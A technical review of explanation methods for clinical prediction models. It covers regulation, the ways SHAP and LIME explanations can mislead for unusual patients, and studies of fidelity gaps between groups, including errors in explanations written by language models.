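Neither US nor EU law has a general rule that every clinical recommendation must come with an explanation. In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. A company whose software doesn't meet them can still sell it by going through the FDA's process for medical devices. Software that analyses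 medical images can't use the exemption. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk systems if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which is different from asking for an attribution for the model's output. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. Most clinical prediction models that the Act treats as high-risk are high-risk because they are medical devices, which a different part of the Act covers, so Article 86 doesn't apply to them.

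## Why might an explanation fail for an unusual patient?

A third invented patient, a man in his fifties, is in intensive care after a bleed in his gut. The digested blood has pushed up his urea, but his kidneys are healthy and his creatinine is normal. In the training data, almost everyone with high urea had failing kidneys. The model gives him a 45% risk of death. At least three things could be wrong when a doctor reads the explanation of this prediction.

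An explanation may be faithful to the model even when the model is wrong about the patient. If the model added 20 percentage points because of his urea, an explanation that attributes 20 points to urea is faithful. That explanation can help a doctor who knows about the bleed see the mistake and discount the alert.

The explanation may be wrong about how the model produced its score. For example, the 20 points might have come from the number of blood tests staff ordered overnight, but the explanation attributes them to urea. The doctor then discounts the alert for a reason unrelated to how the model produced it.

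An explanation may also fail because the model's output for an unusual patient is arbitrary. Suppose a patient has high urea and normal creatinine, a combination nobody in the training data had, and the model puts his risk at 45%. If the developers retrained the model on the same records from a different random starting point, his predicted risk might be 15%, while everyone else's barely changed. An explanation of the 45% could be completely faithful to the model the hospital installed and still have no medical meaning, because the number wasn't based on evidence about patients like him.

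An explanation can fail for an unusual patient because it misreports how the model reached its output, because the model is wrong about that patient, or because the model's output is arbitrary. A claim that explanations "get worse" for unusual patients could refer to any of these problems. Deletion tests and surrogate scores can detect only misreporting, because it is the only one that is a failure of faithfulness. Researchers need outcomes from similar patients to detect a wrong model, and a second model for comparison to detect an arbitrary output.

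### Two tests that always agree

A model's output for a patient is more likely to be arbitrary when the training data include few similar patients. If 3 of 12 patients with a rare condition died, the death rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 53%. One or two more deaths could change a flexible model's output for the whole group.

When the training data contain no cases similar to a new patient, two models can fit the data perfectly and still disagree about that patient. Let *C* be 1 if a patient's creatinine is high and 0 if it is normal, and define *U* the same way for urea. In the training data, half the patients are high on both (1,1) and half are normal on both (0,0). Model A outputs 1, an alert, exactly when *C* is 1. Model B outputs 1 exactly when *C* and *U* are both 1. The two models give the same output for every training patient, so evaluating them on those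 patients cannot distinguish them.

With two inputs, the Shapley formula reduces to

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12\bigl[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(C,U)-v(U)\bigr]$$

and the formula for *φ*ᵤ swaps the two letters. *v*(∅) is the average output over the training patients, which is 0.5 for both models. To get *v*(*C*), the software fixes *C* at the patient's value, fills in *U* from the training patients and averages the outputs.

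For an ordinary patient with high results on both tests, model B's output with *C* fixed at 1 depends on *U*. Half of the training patients have *U* = 1, so *v*(*C*) = 0.5. By the same reasoning, *v*(*U*) = 0.5, and with both values known the output is 1. Creatinine therefore gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and so does urea.

Suppose a patient has high creatinine and normal urea (1,0). B never raises an alert when urea is normal, so *v*(*U*) and *v*(*C*,*U*) are both 0, while *v*(*C*) is still 0.5. Creatinine gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0) = 0, and urea gets ½(0 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.5.

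| Patient (*C*, *U*) | Model | *v*(∅) | *v*(*C*) | *v*(*U*) | *v*(*C*,*U*) | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1,1) | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the new patient, model A raises an alert, and the explanation attributes it to high creatinine. Model B raises no alert, and the explanation attributes this to normal urea. Both explanations are faithful, but the output is arbitrary because both models fit the training data equally well and the hospital could have ended up with either.

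One of the two models must also be wrong about this patient. Creatinine comes from muscle, so he may be a bodybuilder with healthy kidneys, in which case B is right. But the liver makes urea, so his liver and kidneys may both be failing, in which case A is right. A doctor might find either explanation convincing.

The calculation proves that this can happen, but not that it is common. Hooker and Mentch (2019) provide some experimental evidence in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They trained 100 small neural networks on simulated data with two strongly correlated inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The networks disagreed much more where one input was high and the other low, a combination that hardly occurred in the training data.

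### Records that belong to nobody

The table also shows that the explanations for an ordinary patient can differ between A and B, even though the two models give identical outputs for every training patient. To explain an alert for a patient with two high results, the software runs each model on records with one high result and one normal one. Those records are off-data inputs, and A and B give different outputs for them.

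Off-data inputs are a problem for ordinary patients too, and in this example they affect the ordinary patient more. For the patient with high creatinine and normal urea, every filled-in record matches either a training patient or the patient himself. With dozens of inputs, the software would create off-data records for nearly everyone. An unusual patient might get stranger ones, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

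Hooker and Mentch studied how models behave on unrealistic patient records. They examined permutation importance, a global method that shuffles one input's values between patients and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

In one simulation, ten inputs affected the outcome by known amounts, and two of them were strongly correlated. For random forests and neural networks, the measure ranked the correlated pair above three other inputs that mattered just as much, and often above one that mattered more. For a linear model, the ranking was correct.

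They traced the forests' errors to the way trees handle regions without training data. The forests' output depended almost entirely on the relevant input in regions that had data. In the empty regions, each tree reused an average from some region that had data, so the irrelevant input began to affect the output. Shuffling moved records into the empty regions often enough to make the irrelevant input look important.

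Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, likewise call unrestricted shuffling flawed because it forces models to extrapolate, and propose alternatives that reduce the problem. Both papers are mainly about global measures. SHAP usually mixes records in much the same way when it fills in omitted features, so its attributions should be open to the same errors, but this is an inference from the papers' results.

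Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because it describes the model's behavior near real records. This is less reassuring for an unusual patient, whose record may have no other real records nearby.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The attributions in the table are marginal Shapley values (also called interventional), which fill in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. Conditional Shapley values use only replacements that fit what is known:

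$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *S* is the set of known inputs, *S̄* is the set of remaining inputs, and *z* is a patient from the background data. If the patient being explained has high creatinine, the conditional version averages over background patients with high creatinine. In the example, all of those patients also had high urea.

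This changes the attributions for an ordinary patient with two high results. Knowing either result is enough to predict an alert, so *v*(*C*) and *v*(*U*) are both 1, and creatinine and urea get 0.25 each, whichever model is in use. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) prove in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that any two models that give the same outputs across the data distribution get the same conditional explanations there, because the calculation never runs them anywhere else.

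The drawback is that an input can get credit even if the model doesn't use it. Model A doesn't use urea, yet urea gets half of the credit for its alert. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect with a survey of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input but is correlated with waist circumference. Marginal Shapley values gave it none.

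Frye and colleagues defend this apparent misreport by arguing that conditional values describe the information each input carries. In their example, they adjusted a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 to suppress its direct use of sex, and it gave the same prediction as before for 98.5% of people. The overall marginal attribution to sex fell to zero, while the conditional attribution stayed close to its original value. An auditor who looked only at marginal values would conclude that sex no longer played any part, even though almost all the predictions were unchanged.

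Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether to use marginal or conditional values. Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal values for almost every purpose because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for managing risk because marginal values can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the question, and they test each kind on a task that suits it. For loan applicants, they set the inputs with the largest attributions to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used marginal attributions to choose the inputs. This result was almost certain, since in a linear model the marginal attribution equals the change that the test makes. In a biological task, they simulated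 a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with conditional attributions, which spread credit over correlated genes that the model had left out.

Marginal values seem the better default for a doctor who wants to know why the model raised an alert, because that is a question about the model. But they depend partly on the model's outputs for patients who don't exist, so their advantage is smaller than it looks.

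### Conditional values for a patient unlike the others

Conditional values avoid strange records only if the software can find replacements that fit the patient, and for an unusual patient it often can't. No training patient had high creatinine and normal urea, so when both values are known, the software has no patients to average over and has to use the model's own output. Model A's alert then comes with attributions of 0.75 to creatinine and −0.25 to urea, even though A doesn't use urea. For model B, the attributions are 0.25 to creatinine and −0.75 to urea.

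Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Shapley values can give every input equal credit, regardless of the model. This happens when none of a patient's values occurs in any other record and the software estimates conditional values directly from the training data. Fixing any single value then leaves only that patient's record, so whichever input is fixed first gets all the credit. Averaging over every order gives each input an equal share.

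Their example of a model that uses only one of its two inputs shows how this affects a rare case. The model's output is *y*², and almost every record has *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5. A very rare record has *x* = 5 and *y* = 5, so its output is 25, which is 22.5 above the average. All of that difference should be attributed to *y*, but *x* and *y* are each assigned 11.25.

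Ages and blood results measured to a decimal place are often unique, so even ordinary patients can come close to this. Sundararajan and Najmi calculated conditional values for 442 people with diabetes, using a linear model that used three of ten available inputs. The values also gave credit to the seven inputs the model didn't use. Averaging over patients with similar rather than identical values reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

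Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, offer one way of averaging over similar patients. They weight each training patient by distance *D* from the patient being explained, counting only the known inputs:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In many of their experiments *σ* is 0.1. If an ordinary patient's two nearest neighbours are at distances 0.05 and 0.15, they get weights of 0.88 and 0.32, and many others contribute too. If an unusual patient's two nearest neighbours are at 0.5 and 0.6, the nearer one gets about 245 times the weight of the other. The conditional average is then effectively the output for a single record, so one odd blood test in that record could change the explanation.

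Aas and colleagues found that this method worked well when only a few inputs were known and less well with more, so they combined it with an assumption that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. This keeps the calculation stable for unusual patients, but the software then estimates their likely values from the pattern in other patients' data.

In a simulation with ten skewed inputs, the average error was 1.182 for standard Kernel SHAP, which uses marginal values, and 0.199 for the combined method. For one customer in a mortgage model, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method lowered it most according to the standard one. But Aas and colleagues defined the "true" attributions in their simulations as conditional Shapley values, so the errors show only that marginal values are a poor estimate of conditional ones, not that they misdescribe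 the model.

### An experiment on outliers

Frye and colleagues tested both versions on records they had deliberately made unusual. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 inputs each. In 99% of them, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1, so the inputs roughly agreed. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. These outliers resemble the patient with fever, low blood pressure and a slow pulse, because each value is ordinary and only the combination is rare.

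An isolation forest, a model that flags records that only a few random splits can separate from the rest, found every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if the five discordant inputs received the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers when the readings had very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

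The marginal calculation failed because it created outliers of its own. When it replaced some values in a record of readings near 1 with values from a record of readings near 0, the forest flagged the mixture as an outlier too. With so many artificial outliers in the calculation, the five inputs that made the real outlier unusual no longer stood out.

This experiment is probably the most direct evidence that an explanation method can go wrong on unusual cases, but it has limits. Frye and colleagues wrote the formula that generated the data, so they could calculate the conditional values without estimating which replacements fit, as a hospital would have to do from its records. They also treated the reason a record was unusual as the "correct" explanation, which may differ from how the forest reached its score. And they scored explanations only for outliers, so the experiment doesn't show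 that explanations would have been better for ordinary records.

Marginal Shapley values can misrank inputs even when they are computed exactly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some models with yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. An input is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of input values that fixes the output. The proof applies to particular constructed models and assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which would not be true of any hospital's data. It shows that misranking is possible, but not that it affects unusual patients more often.

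### Rare outcomes and the background data

SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's output and the background average, so the choice of background can cause problems when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model gives 1% of patients a risk of 80% and the rest an average risk of 0.2%. The overall average is almost exactly 1%, so the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.5% should sum to −0.5 percentage points.

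Suppose the software saves time by using 100 random patients as the background. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the sample contains no high-risk patients, in which case the background average is 0.2% and her attributions sum to +0.3 points. If the sample contains two high-risk patients, the average is 1.8% and her attributions sum to −1.3 points. The same prediction from the same model can therefore come with an explanation of why her risk is high or why it is low, depending on the sample. A background of 5,000 patients, the size Carriero and colleagues used, would contain about 50 high-risk patients, and the sign would almost never change.

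When an outcome is rare, developers sometimes balance the training data so that half the records are of patients who had it. If they also use those records as the background, the average predicted risk in this example rises from 1% to about 32%, provided the predicted risks are accurate. A patient with a predicted risk of 10%, ten times the true average, would then get attributions that sum to about −22 percentage points. Each attribution would be correct for that background, but a doctor would probably take the list to mean that the patient was safe.

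An explanation can also be faithful but of little use to a specialist when the patient has a rare condition. If one patient in 1,000 has cystic fibrosis, a random background of 100 patients will contain nobody with it about nine times out of ten. A patient with cystic fibrosis will then be compared only with people who don't have it, and the explanation may attribute most of the prediction to the disease, which her specialist already knows she has. A background of other cystic fibrosis patients would instead show how she differs from them, but a small hospital may not have enough of them.

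These examples are arithmetic, and they show that the background can change an explanation without showing how often it matters in practice. Nor does a change of background always affect unusual patients more. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues give the marginal attribution as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where *βᵢ* is the input's coefficient and *μᵢ* its background average. A new background changes only *μᵢ*, so it shifts every patient's attribution to that input by the same number of points.

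### Bends and interactions

LIME describes the model near a patient with a linear surrogate, which can't represent an interaction, an effect that depends on two inputs together. The patient with a temperature of 39.8°C and a pulse of 62 is a good candidate for one. Suppose a model gives him a 40% risk because he has both a high fever and a slow pulse, and would give him 10% if either were normal. If the copies of his record include all four combinations equally often, with equal weights, the best linear fit is

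$$g=2.5+15F+15P$$

in percentage points, where *F* and *P* are 1 if the fever and the slow pulse are present. The surrogate returns 32.5% for him instead of 40%. It also implies that removing the fever would lower his risk by 15 points, when the model's output would fall by 30. This is a misreport, although the fit has an R² of 0.67. If interactions matter mostly for rare combinations of values, unusual patients will suffer more from such errors.

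The unusual case in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) is a two-year-old boy travelling second class on the *Titanic*, where most passengers in that class were adults. A random forest gave him a 96% chance of survival. LIME gave his age a weight of −0.16, which counts against survival, while SHAP gave it +0.41. The two methods also gave opposite signs to his sex and ticket class.

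Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the conflict to an interaction between age and class. When they added sex first, then class, then age, the passenger's age raised the prediction by 81 points and second class lowered it by 7. When they added age before class, age raised it by 27 points and second class raised it by 48. SHAP averages over such orders, so its single number for class doesn't show that the effect changed direction. This one example can't show that the problem is more common for unusual people, but it does show how badly separate numbers can describe a joint effect.

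Most curves look straight close up, but a neighbourhood can be too narrow to fit a line to. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, tested narrowing with a random forest that classifies wines. The explanation had non-zero coefficients at LIME's standard width of 0.75, but every coefficient was zero at 0.1. At that width, almost all the weight in the fit fell on the wine being explained.

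Explanations for unusual patients could have the same problem even at the standard width. Some versions of LIME draw the copies around the average patient instead of the one being explained. If that patient is far from average, nearly all of the copies are far from them and get little weight. This follows from how the method works, but Gaudel and colleagues did not test it, because they varied the width and not how unusual the wine was.

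### Lists that leave out the reason

A short explanation has to omit something. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose approval depends on six conditions. Meeting all six guarantees approval, but six is a lot to read, so the software shows only two, an income above $65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. Of the applicants who meet both, 2% are still refused. The short explanation fails for these applicants, who may well be the ones with something unusual in their files.

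A short explanation may still include what matters for an unusual patient if the software selects the inputs for her individually. If a rare disease accounts for most of her risk, it will be at the top of her list, and her explanation may be shorter than those of other patients on the ward. The disease is more likely to be missing if the hospital displays the same ten inputs for everyone, or uses rules that require a minimum number of cases, as in Luo's studies.

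A short list of inputs also works badly for a patient whose risk comes from many slightly unusual values. Suppose two patients each have a risk 26 points above average. In the first, five inputs contribute 22 of those points, while in the second, 13 inputs contribute 2 points each. A list of five inputs accounts for 85% of the first patient's excess risk and 38% of the second's. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that unusual patients' risk is spread across more inputs is only an argument.

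### Values that nobody measured

Hospital records have gaps, and many models need a number in every field, so software often fills in an estimate. Suppose the laboratory loses the creatinine sample of the man with the gut bleed. The software estimates his creatinine from his urea, using the usual relationship between them, and enters 3.1 mg/dL, although his real value is 0.9. The model adds 12 points to his predicted risk, and the explanation lists "creatinine 3.1" as a reason.

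This explanation is faithful because the model did use 3.1, as a deletion test would confirm. But the doctor would read 3.1 as a laboratory result showing kidney failure. The only evidence for kidney failure was the urea result, which the bleed had already raised and which the model has now counted twice.

Estimates of missing values should be less accurate for unusual patients, because the software learns from other patients how the values usually relate. Filling each gap with the average value is simpler, but it would also have hidden what was unusual about him, by making his record look more ordinary. This problem is easy to demonstrate in an invented case, but how often it misleads doctors is an open question.

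### Models that are simple far from their data

Explanations may be no less faithful for unusual patients, because a model can be very simple even where it has no data. The formula for a linear model's attributions is exact for any patient, however unusual. If the coefficient for urea is half a point per mg/dL, a patient 200 mg/dL above the background average gets an attribution of exactly 100 points for urea. The explanation accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, even if that prediction is absurd.

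Tree models become simple in another way. If the highest split on urea in any tree is at 60 mg/dL, a patient with a urea of 61 and one with 200 get the same output, other things being equal. "Urea above 60" then describes briefly and exactly how the model used the value. Because a random forest's output is flat between splits, a sufficiently local explanation of it has zero weights everywhere, which Gaudel and colleagues describe as mathematically consistent but useless.

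How the patient is unusual matters. A patient with one extreme value may be in a region where a forest's output is flat. A patient with a rare combination of ordinary values may be in one of the empty corners that Hooker and Mentch examined, where the forest's output mixes averages from different groups and is harder to describe. Their neural networks were less predictable in such regions, though each network could still have been fairly smooth.

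An unusual patient could get a more faithful explanation than an ordinary one. The surrogate for the unusual patient only has to reproduce a flat output, in a region where the model had no similar records to learn from. The surrogate for an ordinary patient may have to follow dozens of splits that the model learned from thousands of similar records.

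## Are explanations worse for small groups and rare conditions?

In theory, explanations could be worse or better for unusual patients than for ordinary ones, so researchers have to measure the difference. Most who have done so compared groups such as men and women. Data sets usually record a patient's sex but not how unusual the patient is.

### Fidelity gaps between groups

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely surrogates matched a model's outputs for different groups of people. Only one of its four data sets was clinical. It held 21,139 intensive care records with 49 inputs, and the models predicted death. The other three covered income (48,842 people), whether law students pass the bar exam (20,427) and reoffending (6,150). The study compared the two sexes in the intensive care and income data, five racial groups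 in the law-school data and two racial groups in the reoffending data.

On each data set they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, neither of which used group membership as an input. They then tested the surrogates on a tenth of the records, kept out of training. Their main measure of fidelity was the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model made the same yes-or-no prediction.

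A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups, or between one group and the average. Balagopalan and colleagues define one formula for each. If *F̄* is the fidelity over everyone, *F*ⱼ is the fidelity in group *j* and there are *G* groups, then

$$\Delta=\max_j\bigl(\bar F-F_j\bigr),\qquad \Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<j}\bigl|F_k-F_j\bigr|$$

*Δ* is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average for all patients, and *Δ*ᵍʳᵒᵘᵖ is the average difference between pairs of groups. Suppose explanations have a fidelity of 95% for a group of 80 patients and 85% for a group of 20. The average is 93%, so *Δ* is 8 points and *Δ*ᵍʳᵒᵘᵖ is 10. If the two fidelities were swapped, the average would be 87% and *Δ* would be 2 points, but *Δ*ᵍʳᵒᵘᵖ would still be 10.

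LIME's largest shortfall was on the law-school data, where the fidelity of its explanations of the neural network was 21.4 percentage points below average for the worst-served racial group. For the logistic regression, the shortfall was 2.0 points, possibly because logistic regression is linear, like LIME's surrogates. Some of the 21.4 points may be noise, since the test set had about 2,000 people in five groups. If the smallest group made up 1% of them, it would have about 20 people, and one more mismatch would lower its fidelity by 5 points. But the shortfall varied by only about 4 points between repeated runs, so it probably wasn't all chance.

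In the income data, by contrast, the larger group had the worse explanations. LIME's fidelity for the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and was 6.9 points below average for the worse-served sex. With two groups, dividing 6.9 by 20.6 gives the better-served group's share of the data, which is 33%. Balagopalan and colleagues note that the worst-served group was not always the minority. One possible reason is that a model is easy to imitate for a group of any size if it gives nearly everyone in that group the same answer.

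### The intensive care results

The gaps were much smaller in the intensive care data. Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME and two global surrogates, which approximate the model for all patients at once. The global surrogates were a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers also compared AUROC, which here is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a patient the model predicts will die than to one it predicts will survive.

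| Surrogate | Model explained | Worse-served sex below average (accuracy) | Gap between sexes (accuracy) | Gap between sexes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| LIME | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| GAM | Logistic regression | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| GAM | Neural network | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Tree | Logistic regression | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Tree | Neural network | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

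All of these are percentage points. The accuracy gaps are close to what chance would produce. The test set had about 2,100 records, or roughly 1,057 for each sex if the sexes were equally common. If the true fidelity *F* were the same for both, the expected gap would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_1-F_2|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2F(1-F)}{1057}}$$

which is 0.8 points for a fidelity of 95% and 1.2 points for 85%. LIME's gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 are hardly larger.

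Balagopalan and colleagues report that gaps like these are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gap due entirely to chance could easily pass their test. Neither formula can return a negative number, since some group is always at or below the average. They ran each experiment five times, and the test gives p = 1/32, or about 0.03, whenever all five results are positive.

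The 8.1-point gap is harder to dismiss, because it was more than twice the 3.6-point difference between the sexes in the model's own performance. But it comes from using a shallow tree to imitate a logistic regression, which few people would do, since the regression is usually easier to read. AUROC also depends heavily on a few patients when the model rarely predicts death. In a later experiment with only ten inputs, the model predicted death for about 3% of the test set, or about 63 people, 32 of each sex. If a surrogate ranked one of those 32 below every patient expected to survive, the AUROC for that sex would fall by 3 points.

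The one clinical data set in the study doesn't test a small group, because men and women are both common in intensive care. Even a firmly established gap between them would therefore provide little evidence about small groups.

### Shorter lists and the problem with SHAP's perfect score

SHAP had no fidelity gap on any data set when it used every input. SHAP passes this kind of test by design, so the result is not evidence that its explanations were equally good for everyone.

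The gaps appeared once Balagopalan and colleagues shortened the explanations. For the neural network trained on the intensive care data, the gaps with both SHAP and LIME grew as the explanations used fewer inputs. The pattern was less regular for the global surrogates. The figures in the table come from explanations that used all the available inputs, so they probably underestimate the gaps in the lists of five or ten inputs that a doctor would see.

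Unequal errors can also mislead someone who uses a surrogate to check whether a model treats two groups alike. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the difference between the groups by exactly the difference in its average errors. In the earlier notation, where *f* is the model and *g* the surrogate,

$$(\bar g_1-\bar g_0)-(\bar f_1-\bar f_0)=\overline{(g-f)}_1-\overline{(g-f)}_0$$

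Suppose a model raises alerts for 20% of both men and women, while its surrogate raises them for 22% of men and 17% of women. The average errors are +2 and −3 points, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would find a 5-point difference that doesn't exist in the model. But equal average errors don't guarantee good explanations. If the surrogate wrongly added ten alerts and dropped ten others in each group, both averages would be zero.

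Fidelity gaps may lead to worse decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on a model and on explanations with an average fidelity of 85%. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that over 200 of about 60,000 applications a year would get the wrong decision because of unequal explanations. But the simulation took its figures for how people respond to explanations from experiments on a different task, and Balagopalan and colleagues say studies with real users need to confirm the result.

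### Gaps on other measures

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked at more than fidelity to a surrogate. They used data on credit, school performance and reoffending, and compared the sexes in the first two and racial groups in the third. Their measures included stability, the number of important inputs and the "prediction gap". To compute the prediction gap, they added a little random noise to every input outside the explanation's top five and recorded how much the output moved:

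$$\text{prediction gap}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\bigr|$$

If the explanation has found the inputs that matter, disturbing the rest should make little difference, so a smaller number is better.

They tested 162 combinations of data set, model, explanation method and measure, and found a significant difference between groups in 30 of them (18.5%). Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real, though the tests overlap too much to say how many. The 30 include differences in either direction, not only cases in which explanations were worse for the smaller group.

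Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex. Their results support this for two measures, since neural networks accounted for 7 of the 11 significant differences in the prediction gap and 4 of the 5 in stability. They accounted for only 5 of the 11 in the number of important inputs. Across the four measures applied to both kinds of model, neural networks had 16 significant differences out of 72 and logistic regressions had 12, which is not a large contrast.

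SHAP did worse than LIME here, with significant differences in 29.6% of its combinations compared with 11.1%. In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, SHAP had no gap with the full set of inputs. The two results don't conflict, because SHAP with the full set of inputs passes the surrogate test in that study by design, but it has no such guarantee on the prediction gap and the other measures used here. A hospital that used only a surrogate test could wrongly conclude that SHAP treats all groups equally.

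If a model uses more information for one group than another, a faithful explanation should be longer for that group, so a difference in the number of important inputs isn't necessarily a fault. Dai and colleagues warn that forcing the explanations to the same length could make them less faithful.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found far more frequent gaps in models that classify text. They tested six attribution methods on five language models, with seven measures of faithfulness, stability and complexity. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. A large sample can make a tiny difference significant, so the more useful figure is the 54.8% that also had an effect size of at least 0.2. An effect of 0.2 is still small, giving a random text from the better-served gender about a 56% chance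 of outscoring a random text from the other.

Much of the data Dhaini and colleagues used consisted of pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "she" and "he", and in two of the four data sets the model's task was to identify the gender. Each pair had one male and one female sentence, so neither gender was a minority. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of whether gaps can occur without any difference in rarity. When they trained two of the models from scratch on these balanced sentences, more than 80% of runs still showed significant differences. In those runs, several of the faithfulness scores favoured the female sentences.

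The experiment also exaggerates the gaps a clinical model would show, because few clinical models predict a patient's sex. Gaps were less common where gender mattered less to the task, as in the reoffending data. Group size may matter in other settings. Dhaini and colleagues cite work by Mhasawade and colleagues that examined small samples as one source of gaps in LIME's fidelity.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make the stronger claim, in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that Begley and colleagues documented systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. Dai and colleagues instead describe this work as an extension of SHAP that explains unfairness in a model's predictions, which is different from measuring explanation quality for each group. The survey's claim is therefore not safe to repeat without the original evidence.

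Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if people with the same relevant characteristics get the same explanations whatever their group, and they are mostly concerned with this rather than with equal faithfulness. Suppose a model adds 5 points to women's risk of a heart attack and nothing to men's. A faithful method would give a man and a woman with identical test results different explanations. A method that gave them the same explanation would meet the survey's condition for fairness, but it would hide the 5 points the model added to the woman's risk.

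### When a language model writes the explanation

Some systems pass SHAP values to a language model, which turns them into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether the prose is equally accurate for different groups. They trained random forests on credit, employment and education data, then took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each data set. Five language models wrote explanations from the top three SHAP values and each person's details.

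A common mistake was to present a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The most faithful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the correct direction of an input's effect 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 76.2% and 71.2% for the two smallest models. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in faithfulness between groups, none involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

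They found the cause by changing the information given to the language model about each person. In data on Saudi employees, having between one and five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associated longer experience with better outcomes. Younger employees were much more likely to have so little experience, so the direction of their most important input was correct only 34% of the time, against 67% for older employees. If age itself had caused the errors, relabelling the younger employees as older should have raised their figure, but it stayed about the same, at 32%.

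The errors therefore depended on the values in a person's record, and the groups differed because the values associated with errors were more common in one group. But Van den Bulck and colleagues also found that the tone of an explanation and the inputs it mentioned often did depend on the group label. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote less positively about students when told they were boys, even if they were girls.

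This error could also occur in medicine. Suppose a model lowers a man's predicted risk because he already takes a heart drug. A language model might list the drug as a reason for high risk, since people who take heart drugs are usually sicker. Patients whose data go against medical expectations could then get worse written explanations than others, even if they belong to a common group. The experiment did not involve patients, though, and it measured agreement with the SHAP values, not with the random forest, so a narrative could score perfectly while repeating a misleading attribution.

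Of the results on groups, only the intensive care figures come from clinical data:

| Study | Data | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Intensive care (clinical) | Sexes | LIME accuracy gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 points |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Law school, income, reoffending | Race or sex | LIME shortfalls from average of 0.1 to 21.4 points |
| Dai and colleagues | Credit, school, reoffending | Race or sex | Significant differences in 18.5% of combinations |
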